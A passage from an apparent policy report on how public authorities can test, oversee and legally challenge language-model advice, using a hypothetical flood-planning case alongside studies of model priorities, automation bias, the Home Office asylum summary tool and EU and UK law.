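The last thing to check is whom the model puts first when it can't protect everyone. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models' choices with people's when two patients needed the only available kidney. The models and the people saw facts such as each patient's age, drinking habits and number of dependent family members.

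When patients differed only in age or drinking, the models mostly agreed with the majority of people, who favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. The models disagreed with people more about dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer dependents, while most people favoured those with more. A model with that preference might send the valley's only spare pump to a tenant who lives alone instead of one with two children.

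Larger differences between people and models appeared when considerations conflicted. People generally gave age more weight than drinking, while many models did the reverse. Some models based their choice on a single fact. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever the patients' health or drinking, whereas people sometimes chose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and was seriously ill. In cases that earlier researchers had designed to divide opinion, most models often sided with the minority. They gave more weight to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours a patient would work, while people gave more weight to time on the waiting list.

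Models also seldom declined to decide. When Dickerson and colleagues offered a coin flip as a third option, people used it fairly regularly, but most models hardly ever did. Changing the option to "I need more information" or "Both patients deserve the kidney" made little difference. Even without the coin-flip option, 17% of people's answers went against the majority's choice, compared with 0.2% to 6% of individual models' answers.

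This comparison is a little unfair, because one model asked many times is more like one person than like a crowd. A public body also ought to treat similar cases alike. But when people are split 60 to 40 on whether a pump should go to a family or to a frail older couple, a model that always picks the family applies a rule that nobody voted for, and the older couples lose every time. The confident wording of each recommendation also hides the fact that people disagree about the choice.

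Training on people's decisions helped only partly. After learning from 3,960 decisions by 132 people, the best of four models predicted 77% of further choices, up from 58%. A simple decision tree did about as well. The trained models also flipped coins more often, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where people had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases where people had flipped.

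The majority's preference can also be wrong. The participants came mainly from rich Western countries, and a majority can be harsh towards drinkers or anyone else it blames. Real kidney allocation also depends on medical matching, and the models are from 2025 or earlier. The study is therefore stronger evidence that models have their own priorities than that those priorities are bad. The river authority should compare a model's priorities with the board's recorded standard rather than a poll.

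It can do this by changing one number at a time. With the recorded weight of 1.69 for the park, and leaving aside the danger to life, Plan B is better unless the high wall is worth more than about 560 a year to each town household. An official could ask for a recommendation with the wall worth 500, 520, 540 and so on. If the model switches to Plan A at 520, its implied weight is only (940 × 520 − 357,200) / 102,000, or about 1.29. The official should also ask about a case where a tenant's yearly chance of death under Plan A is above the board's limit. The model should then reject Plan A however valuable the wall is.

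The board can also write down what to do when the standard doesn't settle a case. It might send such cases to a named official or draw lots between households with equal claims. It might also tell the model to list the households in these cases without recommending one.

### A paired test

A model can follow the board's standard in every case officials try and still treat one group worse in other cases. An official can look for this by giving the model the same case twice and changing only the group mentioned. Chen and colleagues did something similar when they kept the picture the same and changed the place name.

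Suppose the authority writes 200 short cases about households near a river. Each gives the expected depth of water, the type of building, the exits, the warning time and who lives there, then asks whether the household should receive protection such as a barrier or early evacuation. Each case has two versions, identical except that one says the household owns its land and the other says it rents. Each version goes into a new conversation so the first answer can't influence the second.

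| | Protection advised for renter | Not advised for renter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection advised for owner | 138 | 26 | 164 |
| Not advised for owner | 10 | 26 | 36 |
| Total | 148 | 52 | 200 |

The model advises protection for 164 of the 200 owners (82%) and 148 of the 200 renters (74%). The pairs with the same advice for both households contribute nothing to this gap of eight percentage points. It comes entirely from the 36 pairs in which the advice differed, 26 in favour of the owner and 10 in favour of the renter. If ownership made no difference, the 36 should split roughly in half, like coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from that:

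(26 − 10)² / (26 + 10) = 256 / 36 ≈ 7.1

If the word "rents" had no effect, this figure would exceed 3.84 in about 5% of tests and reach 7.1 in about 1%. The authority therefore has good evidence that the word changes the advice. The true gap is probably between 2 and 14 points, so it could be small or serious.

Pairing makes the test more sensitive because the two versions of each case share everything that makes it easy or hard. If the official treated the answers as coming from 400 unrelated households, the equivalent figure would be about 3.7, just below the usual threshold, and the official might wrongly conclude that there was no problem.

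The test does not show which advice was right. If protection was necessary in all 36 pairs where the advice differed, the model failed to recommend it to 26 renters and 10 owners who needed it. If protection was unnecessary in all of them, the model told 26 owners and 10 renters to leave their homes needlessly. The statistic is 7.1 in both cases, although renters are worse off in the first and owners in the second. Reviewers should therefore read the 36 pairs blind and decide what each household needed. They should also read some of the pairs in which the advice matched, since a model can be wrong about both households.

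A model's advice can be flawed even when McNemar's statistic is low. If the 36 disagreements had split 18 to 18, the statistic would be zero, but the advice to 36 households would still have changed with a word that shouldn't matter. Some of those changes could be ordinary randomness in the model's output. Running each case twice with identical wording would show how often the advice changes by chance.

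The cases also need to be independent. Twenty flood cases, each reworded ten times, contain much less information than 200 different cases, so the formula would overstate the strength of the evidence. Testing several pairs of groups makes a false alarm more likely. If an authority tests ten unrelated pairs and the model treats all the groups alike, the chance of at least one result above 3.84 is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A surprising gap is therefore a reason to repeat the test with new cases before accusing the supplier.

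Removing the word "rents" from real requests might not close the gap. A postcode, a plot number or the name of the park may carry the same information, just as models could guess the country from a satellite picture. The authority should test a second set of pairs that differ only in the address.

Different treatment is sometimes right. Owning land does not change how fast water rises, so people who own land and people who don't should get the same advice if their buildings and exits are the same. But someone in a mobile home is in more danger than someone in a brick house, and a tenant who uses a wheelchair is in more danger than one who can climb stairs. In those pairs, the authority should want the advice to favour the person in greater danger, and should worry if it is identical in all 200.

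Before testing a model's advice, officials should write down which differences should change it, in which direction and why. Each reason must refer to something that changes the danger or a person's ability to escape it, such as the depth of water, the strength of a building or the time someone needs to leave. The fact that renters move more often would not count, because a tenant who plans to move next year could still drown in a flood this winter.

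## Giving people the power to correct the model

A paired test can show that the word "rents" changes a model's advice, but it protects tenants only if somebody acts on the result. Most people in Nesta's discussions about Consult wanted human oversight, but that term covers both an official who skims a summary and clicks "approve" and one who can take the summary off the board's agenda.

### Errors and value judgements

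Suppose a tenant objects to two claims in a draft for the board. The first is that most park tenants would rather move away, although only three wrote that. The second is that the town should come first because more people live there. Anyone can show that the first claim is an error by counting the comments, but the second is a value judgement that counting cannot settle.

A reviewer should be able to correct an error at once, but a reviewer who rewrites a sentence about priorities to suit their own views is making a decision that belongs to the board. It is just as harmful to send a complaint about priorities to an office that only looks for errors, because the office will reply that it found none and close the file.

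Because the board has recorded its standard, reviewers can treat some disputes about values as errors. If a model recommends Plan A when Plan B is better under the recorded weight of 1.69, the recommendation breaks the board's rule, and a reviewer can send it back. A tenant who thinks 1.69 is too low disagrees with the rule itself, and only the board can respond to that objection.

Omissions are harder to classify. "Road access" is an accurate label for the tenants' warning, and whether the summary needs more detail depends on what one thinks is important. Officials can decide this in advance. If they require the summary to describe every reported danger to life, leaving one out is an error.

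### Six corrective roles

The most familiar role for people is reviewing the model's outputs. In *Ethical Governance of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Yang and Xu (2026) propose making structured review part of clinicians' ordinary work. They want a log of what the model wrote and what the clinician changed, and a way to escalate contested or harmful outputs. They don't test these proposals, but the log is still worth having because without one, nobody can tell a reviewer who agrees with everything from one who reads nothing.

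It takes a subject expert to find errors that the documents alone don't reveal, such as overlooking the effect of the fire service's pumps on the park's damage records. The UK Home Office has specialists in asylum casework assess a model's summaries of asylum interviews. Moon and colleagues, whose models missed the cases that called for a social worker's judgement, also cite studies of older prediction tools in child welfare, where caseworkers noticed faulty outputs and overrode them or got round them by changing the data they entered. Quietly changing an entry may help one family, but the fault remains for the next, so experts need an open way to correct the facts.

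Proposals for an advocate are vaguer. Yang and Xu want patients to have a complaints route and a person who can review and explain a contested output, which is closer to customer support than to representation. In the valley, a housing adviser who does not work for the authority could read the draft on behalf of tenants who are at work, unwell or afraid of the park's owner.

A panel of affected people knows things that the expert and the advocate don't. Moon and colleagues call for agencies and researchers to design language tools together, and cite methods, such as voting, for finding out what clients need. For the river authority, the panel would consist of park households, and any text describing their views would need their approval. The panel would have power over the description of the park but not over the choice of plan, because otherwise sixty households could veto a decision for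 a thousand.

An independent auditor reviews many past decisions and can therefore find patterns that nobody sees in a single case. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a report by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, calls for an independent audit of the Home Office's tools and an official inspection. Using another model as the auditor would be cheaper, but Lucau and Voicu (2026) warn in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* that if commercial models learn from similar text, the auditing model may miss the most widespread failures.

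Finally, somebody has to decide and give reasons. In *An inspection of asylum casework*, Tuckett (2026), the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, reports that inspectors struggled to establish who in the Home Office was responsible for the quality of asylum decisions, and who those people answered to. Tuckett suggests that the Home Office consider having a senior civil servant lead on quality.

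The official should personally write the reasons for the decision. Lucau and Voicu gave six models descriptions of 15 Romanian law proposals and asked for the likely official justification. Another model scored how close the answers were to the real justifications, and the three strongest models got above 4.6 out of 5. Yet all six tended to make up plausible reasons when a proposal was politically unusual. Fluent reasons therefore don't show that anybody weighed the objections. It is better to ask the official to list each objection and state what it changed.

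Yang and Xu want responsible people and escalation routes, but they do not set out what should happen when somebody ignores a correction. The river authority could adopt these rules:

| Role | What the person sees, and when | What the person can change | If others ignore the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Comments before the model's labels, then the draft summary | Any factual error | The summary does not go to the board |
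| Subject expert | The facts and assumptions behind the model's advice, before the board sees it | Facts, estimates and what the model predicts | The board receives the expert's version instead |
| Advocate | The park's comments and the draft, two weeks before the vote | Nothing directly, but can file an objection | The vote waits for a written answer |
| Panel of tenants | The draft text about the park, two weeks before the vote | Its wording | The panel's own text goes to the board unedited |
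| Independent auditor | Logs and a sample of past cases, every year | Nothing directly, but can order a new check | The authority stops using the model for that task after 60 days |
| Named official | All the corrections and objections, before the vote | Whether the board receives the model's text at all | The board publishes its reasons for overruling the official |

Without the last column, the other roles are mostly advisory. Tuckett found that the Home Office had still not carried out a recommendation from the 2021 inspection, nearly five years after inspectors first made it.

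A small authority can't hire six people for this and doesn't need to, because the engineer can be the subject expert and a neighbouring authority can do the audit. But whoever asked the model for the summary should not review it, and the named official should not audit her own decisions.

### Accepting wrong advice

A person in any of these roles has to disagree with the model when it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), in its review of research, describes two ways automation bias can prevent this. People may follow incorrect advice (an error of commission), as a reviewer would by passing the false claim about tenants wanting to move. They may also overlook a problem that the machine did not flag (an error of omission), as a reviewer would by not noticing that the road is missing.

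Most experiments measure errors of commission, which are easier to stage. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice 9.0% of the time, compared with 3.9% for cadets at the US Military Academy. The experiment could not detect errors of omission because participants had no chance to correct anything before the advice appeared.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether a percentage measured from a tissue sample was above or below 25%, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their judgement to match the system's. The change corrected a mistake in 29 assessments and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38 (about 7% of all assessments). Time pressure did not make these harmful changes more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

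That 7% probably understates the problem, because it is a share of all assessments, including those in which the system was right or agreed with the expert. The rate must be higher among cases where wrong advice contradicted a correct judgement. The experts had also recorded a judgement before seeing the advice, so deciding first does not fully protect people from being misled.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. If a form lets people accept the model's label with one click but requires them to write a paragraph explaining any change, they will therefore make fewer corrections, regardless of the quality of the labels.

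*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted four studies that found no automation bias, against nine that did. Five of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by hurrying. All four that found no bias had experts doing a task from their own work, and the studies that did find bias under such conditions found much less of it. An engineer checking flood depths on her own river may therefore be a fairly good reviewer. But the median of 19 seconds per answer in the Consult study suggests that people doing real work are not always careful.

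According to *Trusting the Tool*, asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation reduces over-reliance on it. This finding supports blind review. Explanations are less dependable because they can increase over-reliance, and they reduce it only when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. If each sentence in a summary links to the comments behind it, a reviewer can quickly catch an invented claim, though not an omission.

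Evidence about one way of dividing roles between a person and a language model may not apply to another. Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026), in *Who Does What?*, reviewed 113 papers on decisions made with language models and identified 17 recurring divisions. When they tried different divisions on real diagnostic cases, the choice affected the models' outputs and could affect the decision. Asking a model to criticise an official's draft is different from asking an official to approve the model's draft, so an authority should test the arrangement it will use.

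### Accepting advice that fits a stereotype

People also accept wrong advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Participants did not follow the prediction more when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so the study found no automation bias. But when the researchers varied the teacher's ethnic background, participants tended to accept a prediction of poor performance for a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, with no significant difference between algorithmic and human predictions.

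The researchers then repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor this selective acceptance. They ran this second experiment shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities relied on an algorithm that produced discriminatory results, and they suggest that the scandal made officials more alert. That is plausible, but the civil servants may have differed from the earlier participants in other ways. If the scandal was the reason, their alertness may fade.

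Professional judgement has a similar weakness. In *‘Just like I thought’*, researchers showed Dutch police officers a realistic mock system for predicting crime. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuition, and explanations made no difference. Such officers may well reject a faulty recommendation, but they may also reject a fair one that would have corrected their bias.

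The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination, with 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Their oversight did not prevent it, because they were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. With the fair system, their choices were less biased by gender but still reflected their own prejudices. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the advice.

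The river authority therefore can't rely on a reviewer to make up for a model that has failed a paired test. An official who already thinks that people in mobile homes are always about to leave will see nothing odd in a summary that confirms it. The authority should first fix or replace the model, then give reviewers a written rule for when to overrule the corrected model or its replacement.

### Why more checkers may not catch more

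Zhang, Yan and Qi (2025), in *From Silent Accomplices to Intelligent Colleagues*, compared health-care arrangements in which people approve each output, supervise from a distance or take no part. They conclude that more human involvement does not always improve safety, and that no arrangement is best for efficiency, safety and ethics at once. They analysed cases rather than running an experiment, so they can't tell how large the effect is, but simple arithmetic can explain how it can arise.

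Suppose one reviewer catches 60% of faults. Two such reviewers who work separately, and whose misses are unrelated, would catch 84% (1 − 0.4 × 0.4). If both tend to miss the same faults, such as omissions, the figure could stay close to 60%. If each checks less carefully because a colleague will also check, and catches only 35%, together they would catch 58% (1 − 0.65 × 0.65), slightly less than one reviewer working alone.

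### The asylum summaries

The Home Office's use of language models is a well-documented example of limited checking. A faulty summary there endangers one claimant, whereas in decisions about shared risks it could endanger a whole valley. Checking thousands of texts is about as difficult in both cases.

The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses the transcript of a claimant's interview, which can exceed 50 pages. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), specialists read every summary in the 2024 pilot before a decision-maker could use it, and removed 9% because of inaccuracies or missing information. Decision-makers with summaries took 23 minutes (32%) less on average to review transcripts, and the quality of their decisions was similar to that of a comparison group.

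The specialists had already removed the summaries they judged faulty, so this last result does not show what happens when a decision-maker receives one. The true share of faulty summaries may also have been higher than 9%, because the specialists may have missed some. If they caught only 60% of them, for example, the true share was 15%. Even after the removals, 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, which gave no references to the transcript. The Home Office wrote that its designers had left references out to keep the pilot simple. It also recommended continuous monitoring in the early stages of any wider use.

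The tool went into general use in late April 2026. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that specialists then checked 203 summaries between April and July. At the first assessment, 22% failed. A second review covered 56 summaries, and 30 of them failed, or 15% of the 203. Open Rights Group concluded that specialists had checked about 0.3% of the summaries, based on an estimated 70,000 cases in those months.

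The 0.3% figure is uncertain because the Home Office has not published the number of summaries. Open Rights Group's estimate assumes one summary for every case the department handled, which probably overstates the total. Tuckett put the number of cases waiting for an initial decision at about 58,500 in October 2025, and the tool was not in use for most of April. But even if there were only 20,000 summaries, specialists would have checked only 1% of them.

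The live failure rates are also hard to compare with the pilot's 9%, because the test seems to have changed. According to the department's description of its marking form, quoted in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), a summary fails if specialists find it of no use for getting oriented in the case, or if it scores 2 or below for factual consistency. The form also scores summaries on whether they leave out the most important facts, but a low score there does not count as a failure. In the pilot, missing information was a reason for removal. The live rates may therefore miss some of the faults that matter most.

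The Home Office's main defence is that a person still reads everything. Norris (2026), the minister responsible at the time, told Parliament in *Asylum* that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that regular quality checks cover whether they considered every document. An earlier answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, describes training, logs and a feedback inbox for a second tool, which searches policy documents. After Open Rights Group published its findings, a spokesperson told WIRED that the tools "cannot be used in isolation". The spokesperson also said the department monitors them regularly and has committed to publishing updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

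If decision-makers read every transcript carefully, they check each summary fully, and the 0.3% hardly matters. Illingworth doubts that they do. He argues that the tool saves 23 minutes because people read less of the transcript, so it saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. That goes a little too far, since a good summary could also help someone read the same pages faster. The pilot did not measure whether decision-makers read less or read faster.

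Conditions in the department support this doubt. Tuckett's inspectors, working in 2025, found that 54% of decisions met the quality standard. The Home Office's own figure was 62%, and the target was 75%. In the inspectors' survey, 84% of decision-makers believed that senior managers put quantity before quality. Senior caseworkers should check the quality specialists, but some units skipped these checks. Where units did make them, only 38% of the results for decisions were satisfactory. The summary tool did not cause these problems, because it was not yet in general use, but the Home Office now relies on the same hurried staff to notice the tool's errors.

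The other routes for correction are weak too. The feedback inbox received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth. Claimants can correct the record of their interview, but nobody tells them that a model summarised it. They can't see the summary either, although they are best placed to spot what it left out. Two members of Parliament asked eleven written questions to help Open Rights Group find out how the tools work. The group also commissioned a legal opinion on the tools and wants the Home Office to suspend them. The chief inspector has asked the group for more information while choosing next year's inspections.

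This evidence doesn't show whether any faulty summary led to a wrong decision. The Home Office could find out by taking the cases with faulty summaries, having someone decide them again from the transcripts alone, and comparing the new decisions with the original ones.

### What a small check can catch

The expected number of faults that a check catches is:

faults caught = items checked × share that are faulty × share of faults that reviewers notice

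Suppose a national flood agency uses a model to summarise its files on 10,000 households, and 900 of the summaries (9%) are faulty. The rate is also 9% among the 600 households in most danger.

| What reviewers check | Faulty summaries among those checked | Caught if reviewers notice all | Caught if reviewers notice 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 at random (0.3%) | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| All 600 about the most exposed households | 54 | 54 | 32.4 |
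| All 10,000 | 900 | 900 | 540 |

Checking 30 summaries at random finds about three faulty ones at best and leaves the other 897 in use. On average, the sample contains only 0.16 faulty summaries about the households in most danger (30 × 0.06 × 0.09), so about five samples out of six would include none. Checking all 600 summaries about those households, with a realistic catch rate, finds about 32 faulty ones and leaves about 22 undiscovered.

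The targeted check finds more faults because reviewers read twenty times as many summaries, not because they find more faults per summary. The faults it finds are also the ones most likely to lead to someone being hurt. The advantage is even greater if summaries about exposed households are faulty more often than others, which could happen when those households' circumstances are unusual.

Random checks are useful for estimating how often the model goes wrong. As with sampling comments, the precision of the estimate depends far more on the number of outputs checked than on the percentage. If the Home Office chose its 203 summaries at random, the true first-stage failure rate is probably between 16% and 28%. That estimate is precise enough to show that something is wrong, but checking the sample does almost nothing to protect people whose summaries were outside it, so an agency also needs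 targeted checks to correct errors.

The targeted check would leave the agency with most of the time saved by using summaries. The Home Office's figures imply that decision-makers without a summary took about 72 minutes to review a transcript (23 / 0.32). If a full check of a household's file takes as long, checking 600 files takes 720 hours. If each of the 10,000 summaries saves 23 minutes, the agency saves about 3,830 hours before checking and keeps roughly four-fifths of that afterwards. It could fully check almost a third of the summaries before losing the entire saving.

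### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers need enough time to check the model's work, which is easy to promise but often the first thing to be cut. The authority should work out how long it takes to read the original material for each item, multiply by the number of items, and put those hours in reviewers' schedules. It should never set reviewers a target for the number of items they approve. If the hours aren't available, it should check fewer items properly and publish which ones nobody checked.

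To be independent, a reviewer should start with a blind review of the comments and have nothing to lose by finding faults. Working in a different office is not enough. An engineer is not independent if they review the summary the evening before their manager has promised to deliver it to the board. In the valley, the official who read all 500 comments and wrote down the themes is well placed to review the summary, as long as someone else asked the model for it.

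The reviewer also needs information that the model's text does not contain, including the comments themselves, the flood map, the prompt, the board's standard and the list of facts that residents said the discussion must not miss. People can find an omission only if they know what should have been there, so the tenants should also see the text about the park.

Authority to act is the condition that written procedures most often lack. A feedback inbox lets people report a fault, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the faulty text. The reviewer in the valley should be able to hold back a summary without asking permission, and the named official should have to give written reasons for releasing it. An overcautious reviewer could delay a decision that both town and park are waiting for, but limiting each hold to five working days would prevent a stalemate. After that, the disputed text would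 go to the board with the objection printed above it.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

A reviewer who has all of this can still miss faults. Finding few faults could mean that the model is good or that the reviewer is poor. To find out which, somebody has to plant faults and count how many the reviewer catches.

1. An official who is not the reviewer takes texts that several people have already checked.
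2. The official inserts known faults, such as a false number or a missing danger, and keeps a list of them.
3. The altered texts go into the reviewer's normal queue. Reviewers know that this happens, but not when.
4. The official compares the reviewer's corrections with the list, then removes the altered texts so that none reaches the board.

Suppose the official plants 50 faults and the reviewer catches 30, a rate of 60%. With only 50 planted faults, the true rate could be from about 46% to 74%. With 200 and the same catch rate, the range would narrow to between 53% and 67%. The rate also gives a rough estimate of how many real faults remain. If the reviewer found 24 real faults in the same batch, it probably contained about 40 (24 / 0.6), so about 16 remain.

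The average can hide a serious weakness. If 25 of the planted faults were false statements and 25 were omissions, the reviewer may have caught 22 false statements (88%) but only 8 omissions (32%). The authority should report the two rates separately. It should also report separate rates for faults that make the park's tenants look bad and faults that make town residents look bad, because a reviewer who catches 8 of 20 of the first kind and 16 of 20 of the second is accepting faults that fit a stereotype.

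Planted faults are often cruder than real ones, so the measured rate will tend to overstate how well the reviewer catches real faults. Reusing real faults from earlier work makes the test fairer. The official should also count how many correct sentences the reviewer wrongly changes, since the medical experts who changed their minds did so for the worse more often than for the better.

The board should decide in advance what share of the model's omissions reviewers must catch. If reviewers still miss two-thirds of them after getting more time and better information, the authority should stop using a model to summarise the park's comments. An official can read all 30 comments and write the summary in an afternoon.

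## Disclosure, legal duties and the right to challenge

Reviewers, experts and auditors can correct a model only if the authority appoints them and acts on what they find. If it does neither, the park's tenants have to challenge the decision from outside, and the law determines what they can achieve.

### What a tenant needs in order to object

Suppose the summary still claims that most park tenants would rather move away, although only three wrote that. To challenge the claim, a tenant first needs to be told that the authority used a model, and for what. Otherwise, she would be unlikely to ask whether software had reduced her warning to "road access". She also needs the summary's text about the park, the comments behind each sentence, and the board's reasons. If she doesn't have the reasons, the authority can reply that the false sentence made no difference. Finally, she needs to reach a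 person who can correct the summary before the vote. If she works nights or reads little English, she may need help.

People drop out at every step toward making an objection. Suppose a notice reaches 48 of the 60 park households, half of those read the summary, a quarter of the readers spot the false claim, and a third of those work out whom to tell. Only two households will object, and an authority that judges the summary by the number of complaints will think it is nearly perfect.

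Britain publishes notices for some tools. In the transparency record *Consult*, DSIT explains how the comment-sorting tool works. It states that the tool has no appeals process because it makes no decisions, and refers complaints to the department running each consultation. Although the tool makes no decisions, it affects what decision-makers read.

### Why individual appeals suit collective decisions poorly

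Someone who is refused asylum can appeal a decision that applies only to her. The board's vote binds 1,000 households at once, and no single model output determines it.

Suppose the tool missed the road in six of the ten comments that mention it. One of those six tenants appeals and proves that her comment was labelled wrongly. The authority corrects the label, the number of comments about the road rises from four to five out of 500, and the decision stands. The same would happen if any of the other five appealed alone. The six would have to complain together to show that the tool had missed most of the warnings about a danger to life.

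Rights over personal data have a similar limit. In the EU and the UK, a tenant can ask an authority to correct inaccurate data about her. But the most damaging sentence in the summary, the claim that "most park tenants would rather move away", identifies nobody, so she probably can't use that right to have it corrected.

Cost is another obstacle. The two plans differ by 1,700 a year, so if a court case costs 30,000, one household would need almost 18 years to recover it. If 60 households share the cost, each pays 500.

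A group complaint solves some of this if whoever receives it can examine all the comments, not just the complainants' own. The group still has to agree on what to ask for, which is hard if some tenants want the second road and others want help to move.

Public comment on the summary itself is cheaper and comes earlier. The authority publishes the draft before the vote, and anyone can point out errors. But this leaves the checking to residents, and an organised campaign could submit so many comments that officials miss the tenants' corrections. Officials should therefore check each correction against the original comments, however many people support it.

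Judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, is the last resort. A single tenant can bring a case that affects everybody, because the court can cancel the whole decision. But the court won't usually choose between Plan A and Plan B. If the tenants win, the board will probably have to decide again, and it may lawfully reach the same result.

### The European Union

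The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, postponed most of these duties because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Labelling AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |
| Explaining individual decisions based on a high-risk system | 2 August 2026 |
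| Human oversight, impact assessment and notice for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Compliance for public authorities' high-risk systems that were on the market before that date | 2 August 2030 |

The August 2030 deadline can also cover later purchases. If a supplier first sells a system in 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design, an authority can buy another copy in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply. Suppliers often update language models, so whether the deadline applies will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

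Once the duties apply, Article 14 will require suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can override or stop them and stay alert to automation bias. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, these organisations must also tell people when they use high-risk AI in decisions about them.

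The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use such a system. They must describe how and how often they will use it, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it, and how people can complain. They must then send the results to a regulator. Article 27 does not require them to consult the affected groups.

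*Article 86* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives people a right to an explanation when a decision made using a high-risk AI system significantly affects them. They can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right has applied since August, but the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anybody can use it yet.

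Most of this probably wouldn't help the park. The law firm Cuatrecasas lists the eight areas in Annex III as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Summarising comments on a flood plan doesn't clearly belong to any of them, since "democratic processes" means elections and referendums. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* explains that critical infrastructure covers safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Even if a regulator interpreted that area broadly enough to include floodwalls, the tenants wouldn't get an impact assessment or an explanation, because Articles 27 and 86 both exclude it.

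By contrast, Annex III does cover a model that decides which homes get the fire service's pumps first, because it includes systems that set priorities for sending emergency responders. An authority couldn't avoid the duties by having a person approve each choice. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement does not change a system's classification under the European Commission's draft guidelines, though the rules for high-risk systems require that involvement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives August 2027 as the deadline for final guidelines.

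The labelling duty is the most likely to apply in the valley, because it is not limited to high-risk systems. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* confirms that it covers text published to inform the public. But Pearl Cohen's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations* points out that an authority need not label a text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This exception makes sense for a newspaper whose editor answers for every article. In the valley, it would let the authority omit the label even if the reviewer missed the road, which is when the tenants most need to know that a model wrote the summary.

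Public bodies that enforce equality law can now ask the AI regulator for documents that the Act requires, and the regulator must obtain them from the supplier or user if necessary. This could help a group more than an individual right would, because an equality body can look for patterns. But if the Act requires no documents for the river authority's tool, an equality body cannot obtain any this way.

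### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, so tenants would rely on older law. The Public Sector Equality Duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public bodies to have "due regard" to eliminating discrimination, advancing equality of opportunity and fostering good relations between groups. They must properly consider these aims but don't have to achieve a particular result.

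The duty can apply to an authority's use of software. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that a police force had breached the duty by never checking whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The supplier's commercial secrecy did not excuse this failure. By the same reasoning, an authority that uses a model to summarise comments should find out whether the summaries serve disabled people as well as they serve others.

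The duty protects only certain characteristics, including age, disability, race, religion and sex. It covers the disability of the tenant who uses a wheelchair, but not the night worker's job, savings or rented plot. Public bodies in Scotland and Wales must also consider socio-economic disadvantage when they make strategic decisions, and that requirement would help the night worker more.

The park's best argument may rest on English consultation law. An authority must consult while it can still change its mind, give people enough information and time to respond, and conscientiously consider what they say. In *Consult*, DSIT acknowledged legal concerns about how departments could use AI and still read and consider every response properly. One view is that the board can't have considered a comment that no person read. The other is that decision-makers have always relied on summaries, and a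 good tool may miss less than a tired official. A court would probably care most about whether the important points reached the board, which would make the missing road a stronger complaint than the use of a model. Tenants would normally have to bring a claim promptly, and within three months at most.

They would also have to know about the model. The government expects central departments and some related bodies to publish transparency records, but local councils don't have to. Departments don't always comply. Open Rights Group reported in October 2026 that the Home Office had still not published records for its two asylum tools, had withheld the prompts, and had blacked out parts of its data protection assessments before releasing them.

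Open Rights Group's legal opinion on those tools, dated March 2026, concluded that the Home Office is likely to be acting unlawfully by failing to follow the government's AI Playbook and to meet its domestic and international obligations. The Playbook is guidance rather than law, but English courts generally expect a public body to follow its published policy unless it has a good reason not to. The opinion also found that the department might breach data protection law if claimants can't correct inaccurate summaries, and that the tools may not meet the equality duty. A campaign group paid for the opinion, and no court has ruled on it. The data protection point also applies less strongly to the valley, because an asylum summary is about one identifiable person.

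### The United States

Federal agencies follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration but kept the idea of minimum safeguards. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both memoranda to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics, which led to Biden's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

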